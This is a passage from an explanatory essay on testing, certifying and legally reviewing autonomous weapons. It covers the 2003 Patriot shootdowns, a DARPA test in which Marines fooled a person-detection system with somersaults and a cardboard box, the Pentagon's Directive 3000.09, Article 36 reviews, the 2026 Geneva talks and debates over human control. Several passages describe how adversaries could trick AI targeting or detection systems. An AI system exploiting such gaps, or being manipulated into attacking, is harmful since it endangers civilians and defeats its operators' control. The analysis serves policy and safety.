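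The board also pointed out that there were many chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot units, so there could have been up to 41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. At a hypothetical rate of one shootdown per million encounters, that many encounters would produce two or three shootdowns. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying.

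### The Marines and the cardboard box

Scharre's later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a DARPA test as recalled by Phil Root, an official there. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it from a distance without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one stripped a fir tree and walked along dressed as the tree.

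The engineers had prepared for people moving, but the Marines, acting as opponents, looked for ways of moving that the training didn't include. They didn't need the training data or a computer to find them, whereas the attackers who beat KataGo needed a great deal of computing. A human sentry would probably have wondered about a box with giggling coming from it.

The story comes from one participant, and the system had only six days of training. A newer system would probably recognize a somersaulting Marine as a person. But adding somersaults and boxes to the training data might not have been enough, since KataGo was still vulnerable to variations on known attacks after training on them.

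### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out what an American autonomous weapon must pass. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Its main conditions for testing are:

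- The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures.
- It must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- It must be robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences.
- Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from the way the parts work together and that nobody designed.
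- After a change, testers must repeat earlier tests to make sure the critical safety features still work, and test any new operating state.

Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. In the second review, they must confirm that the tests included possible enemy actions. The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot often does. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

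The first condition rules out testing a weapon only on cases its builders already know. SAIL-ON and the Marines' test both avoided this by having outsiders devise the surprises. Testing a weapon only against people walking towards it would not recreate "realistic conditions", because an enemy would not limit itself to that approach.

The condition about changes fits older software better than learned models. Engineers can list a weapon's operating states, such as "standby", "searching" or "firing", and the ways it moves between them. Retraining a neural network may leave that list unchanged but alter which vehicles the network classifies as tanks. Repeating the old tests would catch such errors only for the vehicles in those tests.

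It is uncertain how long the 2023 directive will last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 directive as the one in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had questioned the hurry, partly because he thought an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and the United States might then lose its access to bases or airspace in other countries.

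According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would make the existing reviews a legal requirement and keep the wording about adaptive adversaries. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be valuable because near misses are far more common than shootdowns and reveal weaknesses sooner. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking performance, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

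### Legal reviews of new weapons

Passing these tests doesn't make a weapon legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the protocol, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton.

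A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, so the states that negotiated the article requiring these reviews accepted that nobody could foresee every misuse, and the law has never required reviewers to do so.

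That works for a rifle, because the soldier chooses whom to shoot and the reviewer doesn't have to examine that choice. An autonomous weapon makes some of that choice itself, so its "expected use" includes whatever it will recognize as a target. The lawyer reviewing it therefore needs much the same evidence as the test engineer. Article 36 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and no outside body checks a state's answer.

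Wood and Hamilton worry about speed, because armed forces want to retrain models on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than producing the next. If a firm retrains its model every two weeks and testing takes twelve weeks (both figures are invented), the tested version will be six versions out of date when testing ends. If reviewers find a fault in it, the six later versions may have the same fault. Small changes to the data can also alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, so reviewers can't assume that the latest version behaves like the one they tested.

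Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would comment only when the firm wanted them to and would have no oversight power. This would probably catch some mistakes while they are still easy to correct, such as a targeting category that no lawyer would accept. It would do less to reduce the delay in testing, because advice doesn't shorten the trials that a new version needs. A firm could also avoid asking about the parts it was least sure of, so reviewers would still have to look for those in the official review, which the proposal keeps.

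### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

International discussions have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that experts prepared for the convention, provisionally describes them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a meeting on the draft where some participants wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems altogether.

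By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The decision then passed to a November conference of the convention's 128 parties.

Countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on actual rules, but their proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among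 others, for blocking stronger language. At the end of 2026, therefore, no binding international rules had been written for these weapons, though the ordinary law of war applied to them as it does to any other weapon.

### Better than soldiers?

Critics of autonomous weapons often assume that a soldier would do better. Heller, a professor of international law, replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that they are comparing machines with an idealized soldier. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes angry, and they see what they expect to see. Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people ever have.

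Official evidence supports the human half of this argument. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members who believed they were under attack reported it descending. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes another case. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains. Intercepted radio messages, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching, so he gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers.

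Ramos nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion to Heller's. He thinks that a computer might have pointed out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still decide in close combat on the ground. He would accept more autonomy at high altitude or on the open ocean, where less clutter makes it easier for machines to tell objects apart. Patriot fits this view poorly, since both its mistakes happened in the sky, partly because thousands of friendly aircraft had cluttered it.

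Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that flawless soldiers don't exist but object that the machines Heller compares soldiers with don't exist either. They want to judge autonomous weapons by what the weapons do now. Their example is a system that proposes targets so fast that one person could approve 80 in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. They also argue that a machine can't understand what killing a person means, and that the law of war presupposes someone who can. This second objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so no test result could answer it.

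On performance, Schwarz and Renic are right about the burden of proof, because a forecast that machines will improve is no reason to approve one today. But a person approved every target in their example, so it is as much evidence of how badly human control can work as of what machines do wrong. Heller may be right about the future, and AI has improved a great deal since his article appeared in 2023. Showing that he is right would require error rates for soldiers and machines on the same kind of task, with an enemy trying to fool both. Weapons have no public equivalent of Waymo's crash figures.

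Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, makes the military version of the argument about machines and transfer in a 2017 Chatham House paper. She divides tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, and working through a checklist after an engine fault means following rules. An emergency that no checklist covers requires knowledge-based judgement, because the pilot has to work out what is happening and what might help. She would leave tasks that need such judgement to people, especially where uncertainty is high.

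Machines have since produced proofs that nobody could call rule-following, so the border she drew in 2017 has moved. Her emphasis on uncertainty holds up better. A model working on a proof can have it checked and try again, but a weapon that has to decide whether a man is digging a ditch or burying a bomb gets one attempt and may never get feedback on whether it was right. Hunter and Bowen wanted a logical barrier to protect the human role in command, but the lack of feedback is enough to make a machine's judgement hard to trust here, and it makes people's judgement worse too.

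These disagreements are easier to handle when they concern a particular weapon. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and they want the debate to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. They distinguish, for example, software that recommends targets to an officer, a drone that finds its own way to a target after losing contact with its operator, and a weapon that is autonomous throughout. They add that whether a weapon is permissible usually depends more on the circumstances in which it is used than on the system itself.

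The American CAPTOR mine, an older weapon that Heller and his critics both discuss, sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Few things in deep water sound like a submarine. A drone that searches for armed men in a town may use much more advanced software and still be far less suited to its task.

### Can a list cover the law?

If designers could list every situation that the law of war treats differently, a weapon could follow the law by looking up the answer. The principle of distinction prohibits attacks on civilians and civilian property. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains protection by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

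A list can cover a useful part of distinction, such as the shapes of tanks, the signals of particular radars and the coordinates of hospitals. Schwarz and Renic quote Heller's view that identifying combatants and recognizing surrender involve little more than recognizing objects. That is reasonable for a uniformed soldier with raised hands, but much less so for Ramos's example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The camera image may be the same in each case, so adding more pictures of crouching children to the list wouldn't help.

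An enemy makes this worse by searching for whatever the list leaves out. Suppose each new trick has a 10% chance of fooling a weapon, independently of the others. An enemy who tries 30 tricks has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then keep using it, as KataGo's attackers did.

The enemy may want the weapon to miss something, as the Marines did, or to attack something it shouldn't. Someone who knew which flight paths Patriot classified as those of missiles could try to get it to fire at an airliner. The second aim, which Gallego raised, is in some ways more dangerous for the side that owns the weapon. Human soldiers fall for tricks too, but they don't all fall for the same one, and they warn each other. Every copy of a weapon with the same software has the same gap until somebody updates the software.

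Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and lists help only with estimating the harm. Armed forces already estimate it from tables of blast effects, building types and the number of people likely to be inside at different hours. Military advantage can't go into such a table in advance. Suppose that destroying a bridge would probably kill four civilians. On Monday the bridge is the only route for an enemy brigade that is about to attack a town. By Tuesday the brigade has crossed, and destroying the bridge would bring almost no military advantage, although it would look the same on camera as it did on Monday.

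A commander could supply the missing value before launch, for one operation and a few hours. The weapon would then need only to estimate the harm and compare it with a limit. This replaces an impossibly long list of cases with a short one, but the commander has made the legal judgement, and it goes out of date. The enemy can also raise the expected harm by moving families next to the bridge. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but the attacker must still count them under the protocol.

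A fixed list of cases may be good enough for a weapon that attacks submarines in an empty patch of ocean, but it can't cover distinction or proportionality in a town where the enemy is looking for gaps in it.

### Approving a weapon that adapts

Suppose there are two anti-tank weapons. The older one attacks only vehicles that match one of 30 recorded types. The newer one identifies a vehicle from its tracks, its speed, the vehicles around it and anything else it can detect. If the enemy covers its tanks with hay, the older weapon flies past them. The newer one may still identify them as tanks, because hay carts don't leave tank tracks, and attack. But it may also attack a farmer whose cart happens to be following the tanks.

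Testers can check all 30 types on the older weapon's list, though not everything that might resemble one. They can't check everything the newer weapon might infer, because it is useful precisely when it draws conclusions that nobody prepared. The more it can do outside its tests, the less testers can learn from those tests about what it will do there. The directive requires both adaptability and predictability, since a weapon must function "as anticipated" against enemies who adapt.

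The conflict is real but less serious than it sounds, because there are two kinds of predictability. A commander can't predict exactly what an experienced sergeant will do in a strange situation, but only needs to know that the sergeant rarely makes serious mistakes. Armies approve people on this basis, through training, supervision and a record of good decisions. In principle, they could approve an adaptable machine the same way, by measuring how often it makes mistakes in situations new to it.

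Demonstrating that an autonomous weapon has a low error rate takes a huge number of trials, as the statistics on test miles showed for cars. Those trials count only if the future resembles them, and in war the enemy tries to make sure that it doesn't. An army's 10,000 copies of a weapon may also all make the same terrible mistake in an afternoon, whereas a sergeant would make it once, in one place.

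A designer could let the weapon adapt in only one direction. A fixed list that testers can check would say what it may attack, and more flexible reasoning could only call an attack off. The weapon would hold fire if a vehicle matched the list but had children climbing on it, even if nobody had thought of that case. Unexpected reasoning could then make the weapon miss a target, but not kill anyone the list alone would have spared. This suits an attack on a tank that can be delayed until the next day. It is less suitable for air defence, where calling off the shot may let a missile through. An enemy could also learn what makes the weapon hold fire and exploit it, for example by putting children's bicycles on its tanks.

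### Four remedies

Approval of real systems depends on four remedies, usually in combination. One way to assess each remedy is to ask what it would have done in the 2003 cases and the Marines' test.

| Remedy | Tornado | Hornet | Marines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow operating conditions | Probably a help, with criteria limited to Iraq's missiles | Perhaps a help, with radars kept further apart | Little help, since people can somersault anywhere |
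| Human approval | The crew had the decision, and fired | The commander meant only to prepare | No help, since the system raised no alarm |
| Safe default | Holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft | Crews had adopted one, and it failed | An alarm at any movement would have worked, with many false alarms |
| Retesting | No help alone, since exercises had already shown the weakness | Perhaps a help, if the test used several radars | A help against these tricks, perhaps not the next ones |

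Human approval has the most political support, but it helped least in these three cases. It works when the person knows something that the machine doesn't. Suppose a system wrongly proposes 2 targets in every 100. An officer with a separate source of information, such as a schedule of friendly flights, might catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, leaving 0.2 wrong targets per 100. An officer who sees only the system's own display might catch one in ten, leaving 1.8. The crew that shot down the Tornado was closer to the second officer's situation, as is anyone who has 45 seconds to review each target.

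Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", a phrase that Cummings also used in a 2019 article. People would establish beforehand that a weapon is good enough instead of supervising each attack. That avoids the hurried approvals but relies entirely on the tests. CSIS raises the related problem of what to certify, and would treat the whole chain of software that finds, selects and assigns targets as a weapon system, even if no single part fires anything. Otherwise, reviewers may examine the missile carefully and overlook the software that selected its target.

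Approval by a person also requires a connection, which enemies can jam. Under the directive's default, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses contact must not choose targets that no operator had selected. This protects bystanders, but it also lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming its connection. The pressure to let weapons continue alone comes largely from this weakness, which is why Wood and colleagues treat the last stretch after a lost connection as a separate type.

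Defaulting to inaction is safest where inaction does little harm. A drone that turns back from a doubtful target has wasted a flight, but a battery that holds fire may lose the base it protects. Even so, the inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that waiting would probably have helped, and a default can be as modest as checking the track again before firing. The Hornet case shows that people also have to know which mode the system is in, because a default is a weak safeguard if a routine order can cancel it without anyone noticing.

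Software that changes must be retested, but this can only happen after the change. The enemy can also make an old test worthless while the software stays the same. Armies would therefore need to retest both when a firm delivers an update and when the enemy adopts a new tactic, though they would get no notice of the new tactic.

Narrow operating conditions help most, because they make the other three remedies more practical. A shorter list of situations takes less time to test, an operator with fewer targets has longer to look at each, and a default that is safe everywhere is easier to find for a small area. But the weapon has to be able to detect whether it is still within its conditions. It can enforce a limit of 30 minutes and a ten-kilometre square with a clock and a map, provided that the enemy can't falsify its position. A condition such as "no civilians nearby" is harder to enforce,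 because checking it requires the same judgement that the condition was meant to make unnecessary.
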